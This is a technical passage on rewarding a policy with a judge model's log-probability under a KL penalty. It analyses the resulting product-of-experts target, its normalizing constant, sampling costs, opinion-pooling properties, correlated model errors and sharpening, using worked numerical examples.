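When the judge's log-probability is used to reward the policy's own text, however, a floor of −2 nats per token would make the judge's bans very weak. If each token in a 200-token output has probability 0.5, replacing one with a forbidden token lowers the reward by only 1.3 nats, so the judge's factor in the product shrinks by a factor of less than four. With a floor of −20, it would shrink by a factor of about 240 million, and the floor would rarely affect ordinary tokens.

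Evidence from training is limited. *LongR* (2026) added a floor of −1 to a likelihood-based reward for reasoning over long documents, and an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 36.23% to 36.98%. That reward is a ratio with a maximum of one, so the result supports limiting extreme penalties but doesn't show where to put a floor under log q(y).

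## What the normalizing constant measures

Z is the sum of p(y)q(y) over all outputs. In Hinton's matching procedure, each model independently generates one output, and both generate y with probability p(y)q(y). Z is therefore the probability that the two outputs match, which is 0.23 in the four-output example. The product target is the distribution of the matching outputs.

Z, the denominator of the product, is the fraction of attempts that succeed. The fraction that must be repeated is 1 − Z, or 0.77 here, although Mayraz and Hinton (2002), in *Recognizing Handwritten Digits Using Hierarchical Products of Experts*, write that it is Z.

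### Why the product can always be normalized

Because Z is a probability, it is always finite, so any two language models with overlapping supports have a product target. Z equals one only when both models always write the same single output.

Other rewards don't have this guarantee. Suppose a reference model generates a run of n identical letters with probability 1/2ⁿ, for every n ≥ 1, and the reward is n. With β = 1, a policy that always generates a run of length n gets a reward of n nats and a penalty of n × log 2 ≈ 0.69n, for a net score of about 0.31n. Longer runs always score higher, so there is no best policy, and the sum of p(y) × exp(reward) is infinite.

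*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a stronger result for rewards with a heavy tail, meaning that extremely high rewards are not very rare under the reference. A policy can then reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. It does so by making an event with reward x happen about 1/x of the time, which adds little KL divergence because the event was not very rare under the reference. The reward log q(y) can't produce this failure because its maximum is zero.

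Lin and McCarthy (2022) argue in *On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions In Energy-Based Sequence Models* that for some expressive sequence models defined by unnormalized scores, no algorithm can compute the normalizing constant or estimate it well, even when it is finite. Z is easier to handle in principle here because the reference p and the judge q are already normalized. If a developer adds up p(y)q(y) over enough outputs to cover 99.9% of the reference's probability, the missing part of Z is at most 0.001, because q(y) is at most one.

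An error of 0.001 in an estimate of Z is small if Z is 0.23, but it makes the estimate useless if Z is 10⁻⁴⁰. There are also far too many long texts to list. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020) used 40-token continuations and a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens, so the sum has about 10¹⁸⁸ terms.

### Why a tiny Z does not prove disagreement

When the judge is an exact copy of the reference, Z is the sum of p(y)². The negative logarithm of this sum is the *Rényi entropy of order two*:

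H₂(p) = −log Σ p(y)².

Like ordinary entropy, H₂ measures how spread out a distribution is. For N equally likely outputs, both equal log N. For uneven distributions, H₂ is the lower of the two, because squaring the probabilities gives more weight to the likely outputs. The reference in the four-output example has an H₂ of 0.97 nats and an ordinary entropy of 1.03 nats. If a model's output distribution has an H₂ of 100 nats, two independent samples from it are identical with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

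Texts of ordinary length easily reach this range. Suppose every output has 200 tokens, and at each position both models give one token probability 0.7 and another 0.3, regardless of the preceding tokens. Independent samples from the two models match at one position with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and at all 200 with probability 0.58²⁰⁰, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁸. So log Z is about −109 even though the models are identical.

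Models that disagree almost completely can have a much larger Z. In the earlier example, where the reference nearly always writes X and the judge nearly always writes Y, Z is 0.0011.

To separate disagreement from spread, one can divide Z by the value it would have if only spread mattered:

overlap = Z / √(Σ p(y)² × Σ q(y)²).

The overlap is the cosine of the angle between the two models' lists of probabilities. It is one when the models are identical and zero when they share no outputs. In the four-output example, the models' sums of squared probabilities are 0.38 and 0.46, so the overlap is 0.23/√(0.38 × 0.46) = 0.55.

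| Pair of models | Z | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Identical models, 200 tokens | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 1 |
| Color example | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Four-output example | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| X and Y, nearly opposite | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |

The overlap doesn't depend on the scale set by the models' spread, but it still shrinks as outputs get longer. If two models have an overlap of 0.99 on each token, and the tokens are independent, their overlap on 200 tokens is 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. For long outputs, it makes more sense to compare the logarithm of the overlap per token.

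The most probable outputs also affect the overlap far more than the rest. Suppose each model gives the same one-line refusal with probability 0.01 and spreads the other 0.99 over a huge number of outputs that the other model never writes. Nearly all of each model's sum of squared probabilities comes from the refusal, so the overlap is almost one. The product target puts all its probability on the refusal because it is the only output both models write.

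A useful check is the sum of √(p(y)q(y)), the constant that normalizes the geometric mean of the two models. It also equals one for identical models, but it is only 0.01 in the refusal example and 0.65 in the four-output example.

### Bounds on Z and on the distance from the reference

For long outputs, a developer can bound log Z from below without computing it, because J(π) never exceeds log Z for any policy π. The reference is the easiest policy to use. Its KL penalty is zero, so its J is the judge's average log-probability for reference samples, and log Z is at least that high.

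Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, derives the exact gap between the bound and log Z for a general reward. Here the gap is KL(p‖π*). In the color example, the bound is −1.33 and log Z is −1.20, so the gap is 0.13 nats. For the identical 200-token models, the bound is the average log-probability, −122, and log Z is −109, so the gap is 13 nats. In the four-output example, the bound is minus infinity because the reference sometimes produces C, which has zero probability under the reward model.

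Z also limits how far the target can be from the reference. Substituting π*(y) = p(y)q(y)/Z into the definition of the divergence gives

KL(π*‖p) = log(1/Z) + E[log q(y)], with y drawn from π*.

The last term is never positive, so the divergence is at most log(1/Z). In the four-output example, this bound is 1.470 nats and the divergence is 0.569. For the identical 200-token models, the bound is 109 nats and the divergence is 11.3. If two identical models spread their probability evenly over e¹⁰⁰ outputs, the bound is 100 nats, but the target equals the reference, so the divergence is zero. We can therefore infer very little from a tiny Z about how much the best policy differs from the reference.

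One can also estimate Z directly by sampling from the reference and averaging q(y). *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) does the equivalent for right-or-wrong rewards, where the exponential of the reward takes only two values. When the reward is log q(y), that exponential is q(y) itself, which can vary by many orders of magnitude. Chan and colleagues prove that such estimates are unbiased, but for long outputs the average depends on rare samples with unusually high q(y).

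For the identical 200-token models, a typical reference sample has q(y) near e⁻¹²², while Z is e⁻¹⁰⁹. An estimate of Z from a few samples is correct on average but almost always too low. Sequential Monte Carlo, which reweights and resamples unfinished outputs, can make better use of the same number of samples.

### The cost of exact sampling

The filter described earlier, which keeps each reference output with probability q(y), is a form of rejection sampling. Every output it keeps is an exact draw from π*. *Q-Probe* (2024) explains that, for a general reward, rejection sampling requires a number M that exp(reward/β) never exceeds, and accepts each output with probability exp(reward/β)/M. When the reward is log q(y) and β = 1, M = 1 always works.

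The filter keeps a fraction Z of its draws, so it needs 1/Z draws on average for each output it keeps. That is 4.3 draws in the four-output example and about 2 × 10⁴⁷ for the identical 200-token models. Hinton's matching procedure succeeds equally often, but the judge has to generate a new output on every attempt. With the filter, the judge only scores the reference's output, which is faster because a conventional language model can score all the tokens of an existing text in parallel.

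A smaller M reduces the average number of draws the filter needs. In the four-output example, the judge gives none of the reference's outputs a probability above 0.6, so M = 0.6 is valid. The filter then keeps every B and one A in six, and needs 0.6/0.23 = 2.6 draws on average. For the 200-token models, the smallest valid M is 0.7²⁰⁰, which lowers the average to about 2 × 10¹⁶ draws.

For real text, finding the smallest valid M means finding the output that the judge rates highest among all the outputs the reference can write. *Diffusion Language Model Parallel Decoding via Product-of-Experts Bridge* (Shi, Trippe and colleagues, 2026) notes that a tight M is often hard to find for long sequences, and that a loose one leads to frequent rejection. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the ratio between the target and the sampling distribution often grows exponentially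 with the dimension of the data.

Approximate sampling can take much less compute. *Q-Probe* draws k outputs from the reference and chooses one with probability proportional to exp(reward/β), which here is q(y). As k grows, the distribution of the chosen output approaches the target. In the four-output example with k = 2, this method returns B 49% of the time, ignoring pairs in which both draws are C, compared with 78% under the target.

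Chan and colleagues cite a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with KL(π*‖p). For the 200-token models, this gives e^11.3, or about 80,000 samples. That is a lot for one output, but far fewer than 10⁴⁷. The number of samples needed for reweighting depends on how far the target is from the reference, so it can be manageable even when Z is tiny.

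### Checking whether a policy has reached the target

A trained policy avoids these costs because it writes each output in one attempt, but training may have stopped short of the target. One way to check is to compute, for each sampled output,

s(y) = log q(y) − log(π(y)/p(y)).

The net score s(y) from the derivation is the reward minus the output's contribution to the KL penalty. If π is the product target, s(y) equals log Z for every output to which the target gives nonzero probability. We can therefore check π against the target by seeing whether s(y) varies between outputs for the same prompt, which doesn't require knowing Z.

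Zhang turns this condition into a training method that uses samples from an older version of the model. The method penalizes divergence from that older version and minimizes the variance of the net score over the samples. Zhang proves that zero variance identifies the optimum if the samples can include every possible output and the network can represent the optimal policy.

The policy's own samples may not meet the first of these conditions. A policy that always writes B has s(B) = log 0.6 − log(1/0.3) = −1.715. All its samples get this same score, yet the policy is 0.245 nats from the target. The constant is −1.715 instead of −1.470, but a developer who doesn't know log Z can't tell that it is too low.

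The score is also constant for any policy that reproduces the target's proportions within some set of outputs and never produces anything else. It falls below log Z by −log of the target's probability for that set. Here the target gives B probability 0.783, so the gap is −log 0.783 = 0.245 nats. A policy that misses only 1% of the target's probability falls 0.01 nats below log Z.

Scoring samples from the reference as well as from the policy can expose a collapsed policy. Suppose the policy writes B with probability 0.999 and A with probability 0.001, and the scores are −1.71 for B and 3.91 for A. A hundred samples from the policy have a 90% chance of containing no A, in which case the score would look constant. Ten samples from the reference have a 99.9% chance of containing at least one A.

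For long outputs, reference samples may also miss the outputs that the target typically produces. In the example with two identical models and 200-token outputs, the more common token makes up about 70% of a typical reference output and 84% of a typical target output. A few hundred reference samples are unlikely to include an output close to 84%. If s(y) varies, the policy has not reached the target, but a constant s(y) over a limited sample does not show that it has.

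### Each prompt has its own Z

The net score s(y) should be constant only across outputs for the same prompt. If both models answer "Paris" with probability 0.9 when asked for the capital of France, Z is at least 0.81. When asked for a story, the same models may have a Z of e⁻⁵⁰⁰. Pooling samples from both prompts would therefore show large variation in s(y) even if the policy were perfect. The check also needs several outputs per prompt, since a single output can't show variation. Because Z differs between prompts, a policy's J on one set of prompts can't be compared with its J on another.

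Mayraz and Hinton had a similar problem when they trained a separate product of experts for each of the ten handwritten digits. They could easily compute an image's log-probability under each product up to a constant, but the constants were unknown and differed between products. They therefore fed these unnormalized scores to a classifier with an adjustable offset for each digit and trained it on separate data.

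With right-or-wrong rewards, the normalizing constant Z indicates how difficult the prompt is. If the reference model answers correctly with probability a, and a correct answer earns a reward of one and a wrong answer zero, then Z is 1 + a(e^(1/β) − 1), which is higher for easier prompts. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) proposes using Z to schedule training by difficulty. When the reward is log q(y), Z also depends on how many ways there are to respond. An easy request for a story can have a far lower Z than a hard arithmetic problem with a one-word answer, so ranking prompts by Z would mostly sort them by the length and variety of their responses.

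## Which outputs both models must favor

Z is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Under the product target, the odds of output y against output y′ are

π*(y) / π*(y′) = p(y)q(y) / (p(y′)q(y′)).

A high probability under one model can compensate for a low probability under the other, unless one of them is zero. Suppose y has probability 0.5 under the reference and 0.001 under the judge, while y′ has probability 0.02 under both. The products are 0.0005 and 0.0004, so the target favors y by five to four, although y′ is twenty times as likely as y under the judge. A rule requiring a high probability under both models, such as ranking outputs by the lower of their two probabilities, would put y′ far ahead.

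Low probabilities still affect a product much more than an average. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a monster hiding under one of three beds. Suppose two experts each give Bed 3 a probability of 49.98%, but one gives Bed 1 only 0.04% and the other gives Bed 2 only 0.04%. The average leaves Bed 3 at 49.98%. The rescaled geometric mean raises it to 94.6%, and the full product raises it to 99.8%.

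The odds between two outputs do not depend on what else the models could write. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) describes this as a key property of pools that multiply probabilities. If a developer removes every output longer than 100 words from both models and rescales each model's remaining probabilities to sum to one, the odds between any two remaining outputs stay the same. But the odds between two kinds of output depend on how each kind divides into individual outputs.

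### From two outputs to two kinds of output

Let G be the set of acceptable outputs for a prompt and B the set of unacceptable ones. The reference writes something acceptable with total probability p(G). When it does, it writes the particular output y with probability p(y)/p(G). So the sum of p(y)q(y) over G equals p(G) times the average of q(y) over the reference's acceptable samples. Writing q̄(G) for that average, and doing the same for B, gives

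π*(G) / π*(B) = [p(G) / p(B)] × [q̄(G) / q̄(B)].

The first factor is the odds of an acceptable output under the reference. The target therefore improves on the reference only if the judge gives the reference's acceptable outputs a higher average probability than its unacceptable ones. This condition can fail even when the judge's total probability for acceptable outputs, q(G), is 90%, because the formula uses the probability per output.

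The average q̄(G) can be split further, into q(G) × m(G). Here m(G) is the probability that independent samples from the two models are identical, given that both are acceptable. The odds then have three factors:

π*(G) / π*(B) = [p(G) / p(B)] × [q(G) / q(B)] × [m(G) / m(B)].

The first two factors measure how strongly each model favors acceptable outputs as a group. The third compares how often the models write the same acceptable output with how often they write the same unacceptable one.

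### A thousand good answers and one canned answer

Suppose both models give each of a thousand good answers a probability of 0.0009, and a canned, unhelpful answer a probability of 0.1. Either model alone gives a good answer 90% of the time. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each answer gives the good answers a total of 1,000 × 0.0009² = 0.00081 and the canned answer 0.1² = 0.01. After normalization, the canned answer has a probability of 92.5% under the target.

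In this example, both models assign the same probabilities and mostly write good answers. But the judge gives the canned answer about 111 times the probability of any single good answer. With N equally likely good answers, the target's odds of a good answer over the canned one are 81/N, so the canned answer is more likely whenever N exceeds 81. If the canned answer had a probability of only 1% under each model, the thousand good answers would together get 91% of the target's probability.

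Open-ended prompts have far more than a thousand good answers. If both models spread their probability evenly over the same e¹⁰⁰ good answers, the canned answer would need a probability below about 2 × 10⁻²² under each model to be less likely under the target than all the good answers combined.

### Two wordings of the same answer

The target can also favor a poor answer when each model strongly prefers one wording of the correct answer, but not the same one:

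| Output | Reference p | Judge q | Product pq | Product target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, first wording | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.000899 | 7.6% |
| Correct answer, second wording | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.000899 | 7.6% |
| "I don't know" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 84.8% |

Both models give the correct answer 90% of the time, yet the target outputs "I don't know" about 85% of the time. Neither model favors that output, but it is the only one to which both give more than a tiny probability.

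If "I don't know" has a probability of 1% under each model, and 0.989 replaces 0.899, its share of the target drops to about 5%. Its product falls by a factor of 100 because both of its probabilities fall by a factor of 10, while the products for the correct answer barely change. "I don't know" gets half of the target when its probability is about 4.4% under each model.

The result is just as sensitive to the low probabilities of the less favored wordings. If each model gave its own wording a probability of 0.89 and the other's 0.01 instead of 0.001, "I don't know" would get 36% of the target even with a probability of 0.1 under each model. Each model must give the other's wording a reasonable probability, even if it prefers its own.

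### One right answer and two different errors

Multiplying the two models' probabilities works well when both favor the right answer but make different mistakes. Suppose the reference gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and two wrong answers 0.39 and 0.01. The judge also gives the right answer 0.6, but swaps the probabilities of the wrong answers. The products are 0.36, 0.0039 and 0.0039, so the target produces the right answer 98% of the time.

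If both models made the same errors, each giving the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the two wrong answers 0.39 and 0.01, the target would give the right answer only 70%. When the models make different errors, the target can be accurate even if neither model is. If each model gives the right answer a probability of only 0.4 and a different wrong answer 0.59, the target is right 93% of the time. If they favor the same wrong answer, the target is right only 31% of the time, less often than either model alone.

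The three factors explain all of these results:

| Example | p(G)/p(B) | q(G)/q(B) | m(G)/m(B) | Acceptable share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canned answer at 10% | 9 | 9 | 0.001 | 7.5% |
| "I don't know" at 10% | 9 | 9 | 0.0022 | 15% |
| "I don't know" at 1% | 99 | 99 | 0.0020 | 95% |
| Different errors | 1.5 | 1.5 | 20.5 | 98% |
| Same errors | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 70% |

### Multiplying before or after grouping

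In the canned-answer and "I don't know" examples, good answers have a total probability of 0.9 under each model. Multiplying these totals gives good answers a weight of 0.81 against 0.01 for everything else, or 98.8% after normalizing. If we instead multiply the two models' probabilities for each output and then add, good answers get only 7.5% in the first example and 15% in the second.

This effect is well known in research on opinion pools, which are rules for combining several people's probabilities. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys these rules. A pool has the *marginalization property*, as defined in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013), if an event gets the same probability whether we pool the probabilities of its outcomes and then add them, or add them for each person and then pool the sums. Weighted averages have this property,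 but logarithmic pools and products do not.

Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, give an example with two weather forecasters. Both give "no rain" a probability of one half. One gives light rain one third and heavy rain one sixth, and the other does the reverse. The rescaled geometric mean of their forecasts gives "no rain" 0.515, and multiplying and rescaling them gives 0.69. The forecasters agree on the probability of rain, but their disagreement about the kind of rain lowers its pooled probability. "I don't know" gains probability in the same way when the models disagree about wording.

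Changing the weights cannot solve this in general. Among rules that give zero probability to any event that all the experts rule out, only weighted averages have the marginalization property when there are more than two possible outcomes. This follows from a theorem by Aczél and Wagner and by McConway, which *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) discusses. A weighted average of language models is a mixture, so neither model could rule out an output alone. If a developer wants either model to be able to do so, the target will depend on how answers divide into outputs.

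Weights that sum to one help with the canned answer. The rescaled geometric mean of two identical models is the same model, so the canned answer keeps its original 10%. But when each model gives "I don't know" 10%, the mean still gives it 63%, because the models still differ in wording.

Some statisticians doubt that the marginalization property matters. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports an argument by Lindley and by Genest and Zidek that a pooled distribution is not any one person's belief, so it need not behave like one. This is reasonable for opinions, but it does not help a developer whose policy outputs "I don't know" 85% of the time.

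A better defense of multiplying first is that grouping can discard useful information. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes a man who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor gives the extraterrestrial options a high probability, the man should ignore that professor. He would not know to do so if he saw only each professor's totals for the two states.

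The same thing can happen with products. In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling*, two people share the same prior probabilities for two coin tosses: one third each for two heads and two tails, and one sixth for each mixed sequence. One person sees that the first toss is heads, and the other sees that the second is tails. Multiplying their updated probabilities for the four sequences gives heads then tails a probability of one, which is correct. But each person now gives a probability of two thirds to the tosses matching, so if we group the sequences into "same" and "different" before multiplying, "same" gets 80%, even though their combined observations rule it out.

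Grouping would also do harm in the example with two different errors, where combining the wrong answers into one group before multiplying would lower the right answer's probability from 98% to 69%. Ideally, a developer would group different wordings of the same answer but keep different errors separate.

### Grouping by meaning

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, study a method that multiplies two sources' probabilities for a yes-or-no question and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a reader gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning, and an equally well-informed columnist says 80%. Multiplying gives 0.32 for a win and 0.12 for a loss, which rescales to a 73% chance of winning. The reader then updates her other opinions to fit the new figure, leaving her probabilities conditional on a win and on a loss unchanged. They show that, among pooling rules with four plausible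 properties, such as treating the two sources symmetrically, only multiplication guarantees that the order in which the reader consults sources doesn't matter.

A developer could group outputs so that each group contains all the wordings of one answer. The target would then be proportional to p(y) times the judge's total probability for the group containing y. To train toward it with β = 1, the developer would replace the reward log q(y) with the logarithm of that total. In the example with two wordings, the correct answer would get 98.8% of the probability, almost all of it in the reference's preferred wording. In the example with different errors, the correct answer would keep its 98%.

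The total is easy to compute when an answer has only a few wordings. For long answers, the developer would need to find or sample the judge's many possible wordings and decide which of them mean the same thing. Errors in that grouping would make the reward wrong. Grouping by meaning also does not help when the thousand good answers are all different poems. For poems, as for the limericks earlier, a judge's verdict on each output would work better.

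An easier solution for short factual answers is to restrict the format, for example to a single letter or a number without units. If the thousand good answers in the first example are all wordings of one number, a strict format turns them into a single output. If each model still assigns 90% to the good answer and 10% to the canned one, the canned answer's share of the target falls from 92.5% to 1.2%.

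Dietrich and List point out that if a pool has the marginalization property, nobody can manipulate the pooled probability of snow by adding hail to the list of possible events. The product lacks this property, so a small change to the prompt's format can greatly change the target even if both models are equally good at answering the question.

### Testing wording and spread

The odds formula lets a developer test the target before training. The developer samples outputs from the reference, labels each one acceptable or unacceptable, and compares the judge's average probability for the two groups. This doesn't require Z or samples from the judge. If the average is lower for the acceptable outputs, the target will give acceptable outputs less total probability than the reference does.

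The test must average q(y) itself, because averaging the reward, log q(y), gives less weight to the few outputs with very high q(y) and can be misleading. In the example with two wordings, half of the judge's average probability for correct answers comes from a wording that the reference uses in only one of every 900 correct answers. A sample of a hundred would probably miss it. As with estimates of Z, this problem is much worse for long outputs, so the test is most reliable for short answers.

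If acceptable outputs do poorly, the developer can check whether the cause is disagreement about wording or a large number of good answers. One way is to compare the judge's scores for its own correct answers with its scores for the reference's correct answers. In the example with two wordings, the average log-probabilities are −0.11 and −6.9 nats, so the models favor different wordings. In the canned-answer example, both averages are −7.0 nats, so wording is not the problem. The good answers do poorly there because their probability is divided among so many that each has less than the bad answer.

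Giving both models the same style instructions or examples may bring their wording closer together. When probability is spread across too many good answers, the developer can restrict the format or make the canned answer less likely under the reference or the judge. Giving the canned answer zero probability under either model removes it from the target.

### Testing whether errors differ

For a question with only one correct answer, we can easily measure how well the models meet Hinton's condition that experts make different mistakes. The odds of the correct answer under the target equal the probability that both models give it, divided by the probability that both give the same wrong answer.

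Different language models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford benchmark. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

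For two models that each give the right answer a probability of 0.6, the target would be right 87% of the time if they chose the same wrong answer in a third of the cases where both were wrong, and 79% of the time if they did so in 60% of those cases. These figures are only a rough illustration, because Kim and colleagues compared one answer per model across many questions, while the product depends on both models' full distributions for each question.

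Choosing a judge from another company helps only a little. Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture, but more accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known relationship, gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. A more accurate judge may therefore be better overall but correct fewer of the reference model's mistakes.

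Later studies also found many shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. The paper attributes this gap to shared errors, but giving weaker models an equal vote could be enough to explain it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper cites as typical between human forecasters.

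Pairs of models vary widely around these averages. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) took five answers from each model to each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and compared every answer from one model with every answer from the other. Among comparisons in which at least one answer was wrong, the share in which both were wrong in the same way ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four pairs of models.

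In the example with three answers, the same measure is 1.2% when the models favor different errors and 24% when they favor the same one. The developer can use repeated samples to measure this for a particular reference and judge on the intended task. The paper warns that some wrong options attract most models, so a high rate does not always mean that two models are unusually similar. But a shared error harms the product target equally whether it comes from shared training data or another cause.

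Hinton suggests ways to make separately trained experts differ, such as using different training examples, different parts of the data or different types of model. A developer who can train the judge could try these, then measure whether the two models' errors differ.

### Testing whether the judge rewards quality

Even when the two models word their answers the same way and make different errors, the judge may give text a high probability because it is typical, not because it is good. Questions with a popular misconception are a useful test, because the typical answer is wrong and a judge that learned from ordinary text may give it a higher probability than the right answer.

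Shared errors also make a model unreliable as a judge. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others and found that this inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. A reward of log q(y) has the same weakness, since it is high for any error the judge is likely to write.

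The developer can separate quality from typicality by changing one at a time. Suppose the judge gives "The capital of Australia is Canberra" a log-probability of −1 nat. Replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" lowers it by 2 nats to −3, while a harmless rewording of the correct sentence, "Canberra is the capital city of Australia", lowers it by 7 nats to −8. The judge's factor therefore favors the wrong sentence over the reworded correct one by about 150 to 1, so the target favors the correct one only if the reference favors it by more than that.

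Repeating this comparison on many prompts shows how often an error lowers q(y) less than a change of wording does. The versions should have similar length and repetition, because these can change q(y) without changing the quality of the answer.

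## Double counting what the two models share

A judge that is an exact copy of the reference adds no information, but it still changes the target. The product p(y)q(y) becomes p(y)², so the best policy is p(y)² rescaled to sum to 1. If three outputs have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under both models, their squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.46, gives new probabilities of 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022.

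This effect is called *sharpening*. The outputs keep their order, but the ratio between any two of their probabilities is squared, so the first output goes from twice as likely as the second to four times as likely. More copies sharpen the target further. If the reward were the summed log-probabilities of nine copies of the reference, the target would be proportional to p(y)¹⁰, and the first output would have a probability of 99.9%. Sharpening has no effect only when the outputs are all equally likely.

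### The entropy penalty hidden in the reward

Rewriting the objective shows where the sharpening comes from. KL(π‖q) and the policy's entropy H(π) add up to the average of −log q(y) over the policy's outputs, so the expected reward equals −KL(π‖q) − H(π). Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = −KL(π‖p) − KL(π‖q) − H(π).

The first two terms favor a policy close to both models, and the third penalizes entropy. In the three-output example, copying the two models makes both divergences zero, but the product target scores higher:

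| Policy | KL(π‖p) | KL(π‖q) | H(π) | J(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of both models (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0.898 | −0.898 |
| Product target (0.783, 0.196, 0.022) | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.594 | −0.777 |

Moving to the product target costs 0.18 nats of divergence and saves 0.30 nats of entropy.

This is consistent with the derivation of the product target, even though J there was the average of log p(y) + log q(y) − log π(y) and so favored policies that spread their probability. Matching both models at once would take two entropy terms, one from each KL divergence, and J contains only one. J still favors spreading probability, but with half the weight needed to match both models.

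Adding an entropy bonus with weight one removes the penalty. The best policy is then the rescaled geometric mean √(p(y)q(y)), which equals p when the models are identical. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves a more general result about KL penalties toward several reference models. If the penalties' weights sum to one, their weighted sum equals a single penalty toward the models' weighted geometric mean, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. A developer could therefore get the same geometric mean by dropping the reward and penalizing divergence from both models equally.

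The paper contrasts its exact solution with an earlier approximation by Le and colleagues, which uses a weighted harmonic mean. In the four-output example, the harmonic mean gives A a probability of 0.294 and B a probability of 0.706, while the geometric mean gives them 0.345 and 0.655.

An entropy bonus is not a substitute for the KL penalty. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tried replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to write summaries that score well under a learned reward model. They then used GPT-4o-mini to compare these summaries with reference summaries from the dataset.

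At the higher of two learning rates, every run of the smaller model overoptimized, meaning it exploited flaws in the reward model instead of writing better summaries. At the lower rate, the model won about 50% of comparisons, up from 30–35% before reinforcement learning, but it did about as well with no entropy bonus. The larger model never beat its starting point, even though a KL penalty gave strong results at a learning rate at least ten times higher. Entropy rose in the overoptimized runs, and Çağatan and Akgün conclude that this rise made overoptimization worse. Overoptimization could also have caused the rise, since a policy that drifts into incoherent text would have higher entropy.

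These runs had no reference model in the objective. With a reward of log q(y), an entropy bonus of weight one and no KL penalty, the best policy would be the judge itself. The experiments are evidence against dropping the reference, but they don't test an entropy bonus alongside a KL penalty.

### When multiplying combines evidence correctly

Sharpening can be correct. When two sources support the same conclusion with different evidence, we should be more confident in it than either source alone would justify. Whether multiplying their probabilities gives the right amount of confidence depends on what the sources have in common.

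Let m(y) be the probability of y before either source sees any evidence. The first source sees evidence a, so by Bayes' rule its probability p(y) is proportional to m(y) × P(a|y). The second sees b, so q(y) is proportional to m(y) × P(b|y). Suppose that a and b are *conditionally independent* given y, meaning that once y is known, learning a makes b neither more nor less likely. Someone who saw both pieces of evidence would then assign y a probability proportional to

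m(y) × P(a|y) × P(b|y), which is proportional to p(y)q(y)/m(y).

The product p(y)q(y) contains the shared prior m twice, and dividing by m removes the extra copy.

Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and a positive test is 18 times as likely in a patient who has it as in one who doesn't. A doctor who sees one positive result should raise the odds of disease from 1:9 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. The table compares three ways two doctors could both reach 67%.

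| What the doctors have seen | Each doctor's probability | Product | Product divided by prior | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test results | 10% | 1.2% | 10% | 10% |
| The same positive test | 67% | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Two independent positive tests | 67% | 80% | 97% | 97% |

The plain product is wrong in all three cases. It counts the rarity of the disease twice, which makes it too low in the first and third rows. It is too high in the second row because it also counts the test twice. Dividing by the prior fixes the first and third rows but makes the second worse. The doctors' figures are identical in the last two rows, so no formula that uses only p, q and m can be right in both, and we also need to know whether the evidence overlaps.

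Plain multiplication is correct if the evidence is conditionally independent and m is the same for every possible answer, because dividing by a constant has no effect after rescaling. For example, the prior over the correct letter in a multiple-choice question is nearly flat if the options are in random order.

Zheng and Li (2026), in *DeLS-Spec*, apply the correction to single tokens. Their method speeds up speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and a large model checks them at once. Their starting draft model, DFlash, predicts a block of tokens in one pass, using the text before the block but not the other tokens inside it. Zheng and Li add a small recurrent network that uses only the earlier tokens in the block, and combine the two predictions for each token.

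Both predictions reflect how common each token is overall. If "the" makes up 5% of text and "whale" 0.001%, and neither context favors either word, each model should make "the" 5,000 times as likely as "whale". Multiplying the predictions raises that ratio to 25 million. Dividing the product by each token's overall frequency, which Zheng and Li estimate from the training data, brings the ratio back to 5,000.

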